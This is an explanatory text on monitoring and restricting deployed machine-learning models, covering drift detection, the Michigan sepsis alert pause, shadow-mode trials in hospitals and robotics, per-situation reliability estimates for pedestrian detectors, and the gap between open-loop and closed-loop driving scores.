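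These figures assume that the errors are independent. Bourazas shows that if each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the average time between false alarms falls from 200 observations to 38. Errors ten minutes apart in a cooling loop would be strongly correlated, so the engineers take only one a day.

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, tested the CUSUM method on a model that detects breast cancer in mammograms. They used images from women without cancer and, after 60 days, began passing them through a noise-removing filter. The share that the model correctly cleared rose from 83.7 to 87.6 per cent, and with one common setting the CUSUM detected the change in about four days. The test could not show whether this apparent improvement came with more missed cancers, because none of the women had cancer.

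The method needs an initial period of good performance to establish what is normal, which is a serious limitation if the model was wrong from the start. If the engineers at the invented plant had taken their baseline from the first few months of transients, they would have recorded large underpredictions as normal, and the alarm might never have sounded. They should instead measure transient errors from zero.

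Transients also need their own chart, because a sample of one prediction a day would rarely include a transient. At two transients a week, a delay of seven observations is three and a half weeks. A severe failure shows up much sooner, because a single error of 12 K is six standard deviations on the steady-running scale and would cross any of the three thresholds.

### The sepsis alerts at Michigan

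In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used model that warns staff of possible sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier, and nurses were reporting that they received too many alerts.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, and found an increase consistent with the nurses' complaints. Between the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

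It is less clear that the model had failed. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. If their departure had been the only change, and none of them had been causing alerts, the number of alerts would have stayed at 953 a day and the share would have risen to about 14 per cent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, patients the model scored wrongly, or both.

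There is good evidence that the patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues cite a study in which more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died. But COVID-19 was absent from any data collected before 2020, and a model could easily misclassify its symptoms as those of bacterial sepsis. They did not measure accuracy, so their counts cannot separate the two explanations. That would require reviewing patient records from before and after the change to check which alerts were right and which cases the model missed.

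The model may also have been performing poorly already. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* describes an external validation, also led by Wong, in which the model performed substantially worse than the developer claimed, with poorly calibrated probabilities and many false alarms.

The pause was probably reasonable under either explanation. Even an accurate alert takes up a nurse's time, and in April 2020 nurses had little to spare. Wong and colleagues add that hospitals had designed many of their responses to sepsis for bacterial infection, so a correct alert could have prompted the wrong treatment for a COVID-19 patient. A hospital can therefore have grounds to withdraw a model whose accuracy has not changed. It needs someone with the authority to do so quickly, and it needs to keep the scores so that reviewers can later learn what happened.

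### Choosing a restriction

The choice depends mainly on how much harm an error does, whether a person can check the output in time, and whether a fallback exists. When the losses are financial, arithmetic can settle much of it. Suppose the fallback at the invented plant is to run the pumps at full flow, which wastes £200 of electricity every ten minutes, and one failed prediction in twenty leads to a shutdown costing £50,000. A failed prediction then costs £2,500 on average, so the fallback is cheaper wherever the model fails more than 8 per cent of the time.

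In transients the failure rate is 40 per cent, with an interval from 28 to 54, so the whole interval is above the threshold. In steady running it is about 1 per cent, and the top of its interval is below 2 per cent. The engineers should therefore use the fallback in transients and keep the model in steady running. If an error could injure someone, they would start from a limit on acceptable risk instead of a price.

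| Restriction | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Narrow the domain | The failures lie in a regime that operators can recognise in time, and a fallback covers it |
| Advisory use | A person has the time and the independent evidence to check each output |
| Shadow mode | Nobody can check the output in time, but a log of live predictions would help to find the cause or test a repair |
| Exploratory use | Somebody will measure or calculate the result independently before relying on it |
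| Removal | The model serves no further purpose, or nobody is available to maintain it |

Narrowing the model's domain usually preserves the most value, but it works only where operators can recognise the regime in time, as they can in the cooling loop from the heat load. A hospital may have no such measurement for a new disease. In the first weeks of 2020, for example, many hospitals could not test every patient for COVID-19. If operators cannot tell when the model is about to fail, they have to restrict it in every regime.

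Advisory use is a poor choice for transients in the invented plant, because an operator would have only a few minutes to assess a predicted peak and no independent estimate to compare it with. When deciding on next week's maintenance, the same operator could check the records and ask a colleague.

The hardest case is a model with no fallback, because withdrawing it also reduces safety. If the cooling-loop model were the plant's only warning of overheating, switching it off would leave the operators with less protection than an unreliable warning would. The plant could instead avoid the regime by limiting load changes to 2 per cent a minute until the engineers have a replacement. This would reduce output somewhat, but the model would work only in conditions where it has passed its tests.

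### Exploratory use, and how it turns into decisions

A model that is unfit to run the pumps can still help engineers decide what to study. The cooling-loop model could screen 1,000 pipe layouts and pass the best ten to the simulation code. It could also help engineers choose experiments. If an ensemble's predictions differ most for load changes of 4 per cent a minute, the engineers will probably learn more from a test at that rate than from another hour of steady running.

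Engineers can screen layouts with a surrogate, a cheap learned model that stands in for an expensive experiment or simulation. When they pick the layout with the lowest predicted peak, they tend to pick one for which the prediction is too low. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that, even if the surrogate's errors average zero, the expected underestimate for the chosen layout can grow with the number of candidates N, up to a limit of 2σ√(ln N), where σ measures the spread of the errors.

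With σ = 2 K and 1,000 layouts, the limit is 10.5 K. Ma and Zhao also give a lower bound for some cases with normally distributed errors, which is about 4 K here. A model that is nearly always within 5 K on ordinary layouts can therefore have a much larger error on the layout it selects. Ma and Zhao show that a surrogate can fit the data almost perfectly overall and still select the worst candidate. The invented model also systematically underpredicts transient peaks, so it would favour layouts with undersized pumps.

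They remedy this by letting the surrogate propose candidates freely but basing every conclusion on real evaluations. A bad surrogate can then waste experiments, but it cannot make a poor design pass. For the cooling loop, a real evaluation would be a physical test or a run of the simulation code, provided that engineers have validated the code for those conditions.

In practice, exploratory results gradually come to be used for decisions. Ma and Zhao describe researchers who report a surrogate's scores as outcomes, stop searching because the surrogate is confident, or add its predictions to the training data as if they were measurements. The last practice can turn a model's predictions into evidence for the model itself. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which the procedure approves the worse of two candidates with certainty, without any real evaluation.

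In another example, from materials science, an automated laboratory guided by a learned model's rankings of millions of candidate crystals reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known.

To test how far they can trust a surrogate's choices, Ma and Zhao repeatedly give it a fresh set of candidates, let it choose a winner, and run a real evaluation of that winner. On test problems with known answers, the audit results tracked the quality of the surrogate's searches much more closely than the surrogate's average accuracy did. Screening with an audited surrogate also cut the number of real evaluations by a factor of 25. The problems involved choosing settings and designs for machine learning models, so the saving could be quite different for pipework. The audit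 is no longer valid once the surrogate is retrained or the candidates change.

The drift in the invented plant might begin when somebody writes "peak 590 K" on a slide without saying that it is a prediction. A year later, another engineer uses the number to set an alarm. To prevent this, the plant can store predictions separately from measurements and label each prediction with the model's version and the words "not measured". It can also require a test or a validated calculation before any predicted number enters a design document or an operating procedure.

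## How is a model run in shadow mode, and what has that revealed?

Engineers who take a learned model out of operation in one regime can leave it running there in shadow mode and compare each prediction with what happens next. This requires few resources and puts nobody at risk, but a careless shadow run can make a bad model look good.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the version. This covers the model's weights, the code that prepares its inputs, and the threshold at which a score becomes an alarm. If engineers change any of these halfway through, the log describes two models.
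2. Copy the live inputs from the feed that the model would use in operation. At Stanford, the team behind *DEPLOYR* trained its models on a research database several conversions removed from the medical record, so it had to match every input to its live counterpart.
3. Close every path from output to action. In *DEPLOYR*, a prediction can reach staff through a column in the patient list, a chart entry, an internal message or a pop-up alert. A silent run has to close all four.
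4. Log the inputs, the output, the time each arrived, and anything missing. The log should include the cases in which the model produced nothing.
5. Obtain the true outcome. The Stanford system stores each prediction with the patient's identifier and the time, and a scheduled program later looks up what happened. For a model that predicts return to hospital within 30 days, the program has to wait that long.
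6. Compare the candidate with the incumbent on the same cases.
7. Review by hand the cases in which they disagree.
8. Judge the result against criteria written down before the run began.

Suppose the engineers at the invented plant run a retrained model in shadow mode for 30 days of steady operation, while the old model still sets the pumps. Each model makes 4,320 predictions, which the engineers judge by the usual tolerance of 5 K.

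| | Candidate adequate | Candidate inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Old model adequate | 4,262 | 21 |
| Old model inadequate | 33 | 4 |

The candidate is adequate 4,295 times and the old model 4,283 times. The difference comes from the 54 cases in which only one of them was adequate, so the engineers can review those and skip the other 4,266. Only the old model was adequate in 21 of the 54, and 15 of those 21 occurred just after midnight, when the flow meter recalibrates itself and sends no reading for a minute. The candidate's software treats the missing reading as zero flow, whereas the old model's software reuses the last reading. If the archive had filled such gaps, no test on stored data would have exposed the fault. The fix takes one line of code, but it creates a new version, so the run has to start again.

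Late and missing outputs should count as failures. A forecast of the next ten minutes that takes eleven minutes to arrive is useless, however accurate it is. If engineers leave such cases out of the score, they measure the model only when everything else worked.

### How the kidney team found its fault

In a kidney trial by Kwong and colleagues, running the model in shadow mode revealed that its AUROC had fallen from 0.90 to 0.50. From August to December 2020, clinicians treated infants with swollen kidneys as usual while a separate research team ran the model on ultrasound images from the same visits. The researchers later collected the surgery decisions and used them as the true outcome.

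The clinicians had agreed to aim for a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning that the model should find nine in ten obstructed kidneys, because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful. In the silent trial, the model called every kidney obstructed. Its sensitivity was therefore 100 per cent, and it would have passed a test of sensitivity alone. Only the AUROC and the specificity (the share of healthy cases that the model correctly clears), which was zero, revealed the failure.

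The clinicians and programmers listed three suspected causes, all differences between the old data and the new. The average age had fallen from 61 weeks to 35. The share of obstructed kidneys that were on the right side had risen from 36 to 42 per cent. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and normalisation.

They tested age and side first. Adding both to the model as inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Setting every age to zero then gave 0.57, and setting every side to zero gave 0.54. If either had been the main cause, these changes should have recovered much more of the lost performance.

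That left the images, which had changed from JPEG files to PNGs. Running the new images through the original processing steps did not solve the problem. The AUROC recovered to 0.85 only when the team also saved each processed image as a JPEG and read it back in. It was 0.84 with the images alone, without age or side. The network had probably come to depend on faint patterns that JPEG compression leaves in an image.

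File formats caused the drop in performance, but age was a plausible explanation. The age difference between the two datasets was large and statistically significant, and doctors would expect younger infants to look different on a scan. If the team had stopped there, it might have spent months collecting scans of younger infants without fixing the problem. A difference between two datasets is only a possible cause until someone removes it and checks whether performance recovers.

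Kwong and colleagues describe the repaired model as robust on two independent silent datasets, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.91, but the two figures deserve different weight. The 0.85 comes from patients in the first silent trial, whose images had guided the repair, so it shows that the team had found the fault. Only the 0.91, from the second trial, comes from new patients, and it also reflects the retraining. The version without age and side scored 0.92 in the second trial, so adding those two inputs did not improve the AUROC.

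The second trial also had fewer independent cases than its count of 711 kidneys suggests, because it counted a kidney again each time a child came back for another scan. The scans came from 202 children, and the 75 obstructed kidneys came from only 28. The model's results on repeated scans of one child tend to be right or wrong together, so the sensitivity of 97 per cent is less certain than it would be with 75 separate cases.

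The same caution applies to the check for bias. Sensitivity exceeded 90 per cent in every subgroup with any obstructed kidneys, but girls had only six such kidneys and children with swelling on both sides had only one. The paper reports specificity above 50 per cent in all groups, but its results give 48 per cent for swelling on the left, where most of the obstructions were.

Some of the findings concerned ease of use and families' views rather than accuracy. People with no training in the software took less than a minute on average to get a prediction, so using it would hardly slow a clinic. Of 44 families who answered an informal questionnaire, 34 said they most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts. About two-thirds supported the use of AI in their child's care. Those who did not were worried that it would replace contact with a doctor,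 or felt they knew too little about it. The answers helped the team decide what to explain to families.

### What silent trials usually leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched three databases for work published between 2015 and 2025 and included 75 articles. These overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value. Far fewer checked the outputs against a clinical truth established on site, and the thoroughness of those checks varied greatly. The articles also included relatively little about the people who would use the system or how they would interact with it.

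The failure to check whether the labels used for scoring are correct is the more serious gap. For example, a hospital could score a sepsis model against billing codes and get a respectable AUROC. If the coders had missed some of the same cases as the model, the score would be too high, and only a clinician reading the records would find out.

Adelaide University says the review appeared in *Nature Health*. In the university's statement, the review's corresponding author, Lana Tikhomirov, says that some trials concentrated on measures with no clinical use, while others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, who leads Project CANAIRI and was one of the kidney trial's researchers, would like silent trials to become mandatory. Because practice varies so much, such a rule would achieve little until somebody defines what a silent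 trial must contain, since a hospital could otherwise comply by logging a month of scores and reporting one number.

### Smaller falls at Stanford and Great Ormond Street

Shadow mode can reveal declines in performance that are harder to notice than a collapse to chance. The twelve models in *DEPLOYR* predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. From 11 January to 15 February 2023, they ran silently whenever a clinician signed an order for the relevant test. All twelve had a lower AUROC than in the retrospective tests. The fall ranged from 0.01 for calcium to 0.08 for sodium, and averaged about 0.05.

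The Stanford team suggests three causes: changes in the patients, imperfect matching between the two data sources, and information that seems to be available at the time of prediction but is not. For example, a clerk may enter a diagnosis a week after a patient arrives and date it to the day of admission. In the research database the diagnosis appears to have been available from the start, but in live running the entry is still blank when the model makes its prediction. The models did perform better when more of their inputs were available, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The team recommends basing the final decision to deploy on the silent results instead of the retrospective ones. The computing for the whole run cost less than $300, not counting staff.

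Rigny, Biggart and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, report a larger fall. Their model uses the first day's records of a child with a heart condition to predict whether the stay will be short (one to three days) or long (four or more). On test data from Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, it was right in 88 per cent of cases. In a silent run at the same hospital from January to June 2024, covering 1,052 admissions, it was right in about 78 per cent. (The paper's discussion gives 77.)

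The model became worse at recognising both long and short stays. It recognised 82 per cent of long stays in the silent cases, down from 91 per cent in the test cases, and 70 per cent of short stays, down from 79. The mix of patients also changed. Long stays, which the model is better at recognising, made up 73 per cent of the test cases and, judging by the published results, about 63 per cent of the silent ones. That change alone would lower the accuracy by only about one point.

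Late information may be part of the reason here too. When preparing the training data, the researchers assumed that the hospital knew each child's initial diagnoses before admission, so they assigned all of those diagnosis codes to the first day. If some of the codes reach the live record later, the model has less information until then than it had in training.

Rigny and colleagues call the shadow-mode results "consistent with the test set evaluations", but another reader could call the same ten-point fall a failure. The team could have settled the question by stating beforehand how large a fall it would accept.

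It is also hard to say whether 78 per cent is good enough to be useful. The model clearly beats answering "long" for every child, which would have been right about 63 per cent of the time. A more relevant comparison would be with the staff who now plan the beds, but the paper reports no clinicians' predictions for the 1,052 live admissions. Six clinicians did predict the stays of 50 earlier patients, and were less accurate overall than a language model adapted to medical records. The main silent run, however, used a different model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by voting).

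### Sandbox tests against shadow running

Hospital trials cannot show how many faults a shadow run misses, because nobody knows the total number of faults. In a simulation, researchers can count the misses by planting the faults themselves. *Governed Capability Evolution* did this with a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. The researchers wrote 18 sound upgrades to the arm's software and 24 faulty ones. Some of the faulty upgrades changed their input format or required wider permissions, while others made the arm move more aggressively or made failures harder to recover from.

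In the shadow stage, the software recorded where the old and new versions' outputs differed and whether the new version would have set off any alarms.

Shadow running accounted for 40 per cent of the detections, but the kinds of fault it found are more informative than that share. In an average run, the sandbox produced 24 detections of behaviour drifting towards or past the permitted limits, 18 of stalled actions and 6 of weakened recovery. Shadow running added 17 detections of drifting behaviour and 8 of unstable retrying, in which the new version repeated its attempts too often once its observations arrived with realistic timing. The sandbox detected no unstable retrying. Shadow running added nothing on weakened recovery, which the sandbox had already covered, so neither stage could have replaced the other.

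These figures count detections, and one faulty version can cause several. The shadow stage had a smaller effect on the final outcome. When the researchers recalculated the results without it, the share of faulty versions that the whole process caught fell from 75 to 67 per cent, and the rate of unsafe activations rose from zero to about 6 per cent. Other stages, such as monitoring after activation, made up for part of the loss. The researchers derived most of these figures from recordings of the full process instead of running it again without the shadow stage.

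The simulation is good evidence that a shadow run can find faults that a sandbox misses, plausibly because of timing. It is weak evidence for the figure of 40 per cent, which depends on which faults the researchers planted and how realistic they made the sandbox. A sandbox with realistic delays might also have found the unstable retrying. The "live" inputs were simulated too, with artificial noise and delays. A real arm would add worn motors, irregular communication and people walking past, and the paper names the lack of a trial on real hardware as a significant limitation. Those conditions might well increase the share of faults that only a shadow run can find, but the experiment cannot show this.

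### Separate estimates for separate driving situations

A model's poor performance under particular conditions can be as easy to miss in a shadow log as in a test set. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method for assessing those conditions separately, aimed at components such as the pedestrian detector in an automated car. Engineers list the conditions that matter, such as weather and time of day, and keep a separate running score for each combination.

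The score for a situation starts from the number of successes r and failures s. The method turns these into three quantities that add up to 1:

belief b = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief d = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The estimated success rate is E = b + a·u, where a is a starting guess, here 0.5. With no data at all, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is simply the starting guess. As cases accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the guess matters less. (This is Bayesian estimation of a success rate from a flat prior, written in a notation called subjective logic.)

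Herd and colleagues applied the method to a standard object detector and a public collection of driving images in which people had marked every pedestrian.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Uncertainty | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.005 | 0.581 |
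| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The combined figure is precise and describes clear days well. In fog at dawn or dusk, however, the detector found only 5 of 22 pedestrians, too few cases to affect the combined figure much. The method also reduces the risk of overinterpreting tiny samples. The images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. A simple percentage would give a detection rate of zero, whereas the method gives an estimate of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, so the true rate is effectively unknown.

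An engineer can act on the two numbers together. A low estimate with little uncertainty means the model needs work, while an acceptable estimate with high uncertainty calls for more testing in that situation. Herd and colleagues place the fog result in the second group, which is odd because the detector found only 5 of 22 pedestrians. The 95 per cent interval for that rate runs from about 10 to 44 per cent, well below the rate on clear days. That seems enough to restrict the detector's use in fog now and collect more data afterwards. The argument would be weaker if the 22 people appeared in only three or four photographs, because the detector might have missed a whole group for a single reason.

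The car's sensors may not always identify the situation with certainty. If they indicate an 80 per cent chance of rain, the method records a missed pedestrian as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. Outright mistakes about the situation distort the estimates more, especially where data are scarce. If 22 pedestrians from clear days, detected at the usual rate, were wrongly recorded under fog, the estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 25 to 44 per cent.

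The same calculation applies to the invented cooling loop. Its three-month shadow log recorded 26 transients, of which the model predicted 7 adequately, giving an estimated success rate of 0.29 with an uncertainty of 0.07. When a load change is too close to the limit of 2 per cent a minute for the sensor to show which side it falls on, the engineers could divide the result between steady running and transients.

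The method has practical limits. Five conditions with four values each already make 1,024 situations, most of which would have almost no data. The method gives old results the same weight as new ones, so a detector whose performance is declining can keep a good score for a long time. It also treats every missed pedestrian alike, whether the person is close to the car or far away and half hidden. And it produces no estimate for conditions that nobody listed.

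### From labelled images to a shadow log

Herd and colleagues designed the method for field data, including data from shadow runs, but they tested it on simulated data and on the labelled images. The simulation covered 5,000 cycles and eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained uncertain for the rare situations. This shows that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but not that a working car can supply the data it needs.

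Step 5 of the procedure, obtaining the true outcome, is the difficult one. It is easy for the cooling loop, which measures its own peak ten minutes later. But when a car in shadow mode passes a pedestrian its detector missed, the log doesn't show the miss unless another sensor detects the pedestrian or a person sees them when reviewing the video. The human driver is the incumbent, so if the driver brakes when the software would not have, the software may have missed something. But drivers also brake for parking spaces, and they sometimes fail to see people. Somebody therefore has to review the disagreements before counting them as errors, and this review can't find the cases where both driver and software missed the pedestrian, because they didn't disagree.

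A company's total of miles driven in shadow mode measures how much driving the software has been exposed to. For that total to be evidence of performance, the company would also have to publish how it established what was on the road, how many errors it found in each situation, and whether the software changed during that driving. According to Herd and colleagues, ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, recognises arguments based on a component's record in use but does not prescribe how to build one for a learned component whose performance varies with the conditions.

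Air traffic control has an advantage here because radar records where every aircraft went. A learned model's prediction of an aircraft's height five minutes ahead could be checked against the true height five minutes later, much as the cooling-loop model's predictions are. The outcome is harder to define for a model that proposes instructions to pilots. When the controller gives a different instruction, the aircraft follows that one, and the radar record doesn't show what would have happened under the model's proposal.

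## What can shadow mode not show?

Every shadow log has the same limit as the air traffic controller's radar record. It covers the model's outputs only in situations that resulted from other actions, not in those the model's own actions would have led to. In the invented plant, the fixed rule ran the pumps at full flow through all 26 transients in the three-month log. If the learned model had been in control, the flow would sometimes have been lower and the loop hotter. The engineers have no record of how well the model predicts in that state.

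Shadow mode cannot show how a model's outputs would change the conditions it has to handle next. This limit matters much more for a controller, whose actions help create those conditions, than for a model that reads X-rays, where it hardly matters because the reading does not alter the X-ray.

### How a small error grows

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) analyse a learner that copies an expert, as a driving model copies a human driver. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability e at each step in the states the expert visits, and the penalty for any step is at most 1. Over T steps in control, the learner's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²e, a bound they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, compared with 0.1 (Te)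 if errors did not compound.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation of why errors can grow with the square of a run's length. If the learner has a chance e of making its first mistake at each step, the chance that this mistake falls on step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it gets that step and all later ones wrong, which is T − t + 1 steps in a run of T. With e = 0.001, a 100-step run has an average of 4.9 wrong steps. About nine runs in ten contain no mistake, and the tenth is wrong for half its length on average. Over 200 steps the average rises to 18.8, nearly four times as many. A shadow log would show 99.9 per cent agreement with the expert in both cases.

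T²e is a worst case. Ross and colleagues show that if the expert could recover from any single mistake with an extra loss of at most u, the learner's extra loss is at most uTe. With u = 3, that is only 0.3. But e here is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, which shadow mode cannot measure because it records only the states that the incumbent reaches.

Theorists have since found both better and worse cases. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that the learner's shortfall relative to the expert can grow no faster than in proportion to T under four conditions: the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the learner uses the same rule at every step, that rule can represent the expert's behaviour, and training uses the logarithmic loss, a measure of error. In their tests on a simulated walking robot, longer tasks did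 not make the learner worse relative to the expert.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a less favourable result for actions on a continuous scale, such as a pump speed. For smooth, deterministic learners, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where disturbances die out by themselves. The walking robot also had continuous actions, so this growth is not inevitable. The paper also proves that simple copying works well if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of states. A plant that always runs its pumps by one fixed rule may collect years of data without covering that range.

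### Open-loop scores and actual driving

Driving research has the most direct evidence on this gap, because researchers can score a model against recorded human driving and then let the same model drive in a simulator. The score against recordings is an open-loop measure, like a score computed from a shadow log.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models to steer from camera images. Among the half with the lowest open-loop error, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. Average error can miss such failures because one large error in a turn barely changes it.

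The correlation rose to 0.77 when the models were also scored on images from cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side. These images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. Engineers with a shadow log could do something similar by separately scoring the shadow model on the moments when the incumbent went off course and recovered.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that one planner could score higher than another in open-loop evaluation but lower in closed-loop evaluation. All the scores below run from 0 to 100.

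| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other traffic replayed | Closed loop, other traffic reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Simple driving rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Improved rule | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Improved rule with a learned addition | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human driving | 100 | 94 | 80 |

In one scenario, the simple rule stayed safely on the road but had a large open-loop error because it chose a different lane from the human driver. The learned planner chose the same lane as the driver, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

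The learned addition in the fourth row changes only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's steering controller does not use. It doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving.

More recent models show the same weakness when researchers score them by distance from the human path. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven models and found no significant relation between that distance and closed-loop driving. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the seven pairs they list give −0.14. A model called UniAD had the smallest distance and the second-worst driving score. In separate tests cited by *LaWanle* (2026), UniAD collided in 89 per cent of runs involving a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle, though these situations are harder than everyday driving.

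Better open-loop measures help predict closed-loop driving. One newer score measures whether the planned path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress. Across eight models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between this score and closed-loop driving. But SafeDrive, which had the best collision result, ranked third in open loop and only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but the rules they describe for this comparison exclude those penalties from the driving score, so the cause is uncertain. Collision results alone had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight models scored similarly, between 97.8 and 99.5.

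Some evidence also favours open-loop scores. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports that closed-loop failures fell steadily as the company used more computing power to train one family of models, much as open-loop errors did. Open-loop scores may therefore be a fair guide to whether a larger version of the same design is better, but a poor one for choosing between two designs. An operator who has retrained the incumbent is closer to Waymo's situation, but the retrained model can still do worse in one regime even if its average score improves.

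*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) adds a more mechanical cause, which is that a planned path can lie close to the human driver's and still be hard for the car's controller to follow. Similarly, the cooling-loop model could command a change of speed that the pump motor cannot deliver, and a shadow run would not reveal this because the command never reaches the pump.

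### Outcomes that staff change or never record

A correct warning can look false in shadow mode if the staff notice and prevent the danger themselves. Suppose the invented plant tests a silent overheating alarm over 1,000 load changes, 100 of which would push the loop past its alarm temperature if nobody acted. The operators spot 60 of these on their own and open a bypass valve in time.

| | Model warned | Model did not warn |
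|---|---|---|
| Operators prevented overheating | 56 | 4 |
| Loop overheated | 24 | 16 |
| Loop was never going to overheat | 45 | 855 |

The model warned of 80 of the 100 dangerous changes, and 64 per cent of its 125 warnings were correct. An engineer who compares the warnings with the measured temperatures sees only 40 cases of overheating, because the operators prevented the other 60. The model warned of 60 per cent of those 40 cases, and only 19 per cent of its warnings appear correct. If the operators had prevented every case, all 125 warnings would have looked false.

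The engineers can correct some of this if the log also records when the valve opened. They could use the simulation code to estimate the peak that would have followed if the valve had stayed shut. They should not count every opening as a prevented peak, because operators sometimes open the valve when they don't need to.

Some outcomes enter the record only if somebody orders a test. Suppose 100 patients have an infection, but the staff suspect and test only 60 of them. The records list the other 40 as uninfected. Model A flags only the 60 tested patients, while model B flags 30 of them and all 40 untested patients. According to the records, A finds every infection and B finds half, but A actually finds 60 per cent and B finds 70 per cent. The hospital would choose the wrong model unless it tested a random sample of patients, whether or not anyone suspected an infection.

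### Inputs that carry the staff's own suspicions

A model can also score well because its inputs reflect what staff already think. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined this in the Epic Sepsis Model, whose alerts the University of Michigan's hospital paused in 2020. The model updates its score every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics.

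The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. Kamran and colleagues counted staff as having recognised the illness when they first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, staff placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
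|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A sepsis alert is most useful before the staff suspect sepsis, and in that period the model did no better than chance. A hospital that evaluated the model's predictions over the patient's whole stay would still think it had a good model. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, says she suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

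Leaked suspicion probably explains only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The record also contains less information early in a stay, with a median of 22 orders at the first sign of recognition, against 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used no orders, only information such as vital signs and past visits, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

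The scoring method may have lowered the figure further. The study used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off. That period was often only a few hours for a patient with sepsis, but it could be the whole stay for a patient who never had such an order, which gave that patient many more chances of a high score.

The orders are also an imperfect sign of what staff were thinking, since a doctor may order a lactate test routinely or suspect sepsis before ordering anything. The comparison is still worth copying. The Michigan scores came from a model in service, but a silent run of the same model would have the same problem. Its evaluators would need to log when staff first acted and count only predictions made before then.

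### The effect of showing the output

Shadow mode measures a model's predictions, but the benefit also depends on how staff respond to them. A model that warns early and correctly in shadow mode may still bring no benefit once staff can see its warnings. They may ignore the model, follow it when it is wrong, or lack the bed or drug they need to respond. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis received antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the Epic model.

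### Must anyone act on a silent warning?

Suppose a model in shadow mode predicts that a patient has a very high risk of sepsis, and a researcher sees the score while there is still time to treat. The patient could die if the researcher says nothing. But telling the doctor turns the trial into advisory use before anyone knows whether the advice is good, and it changes the outcome the researchers set out to record.

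The strength of the duty depends on how reliable the warnings are, which the trial is supposed to establish. If the model performed as the Epic model did before clinicians showed any sign of recognizing sepsis, 19 out of 20 calls would concern patients without sepsis. Those calls could lead to needless antibiotics or draw a nurse away from a sicker patient. Such an unreliable score is a weak reason to interrupt. But a reviewer who notices a dangerous potassium result in the record that nobody has answered should phone the ward, as anyone would if there were no model.

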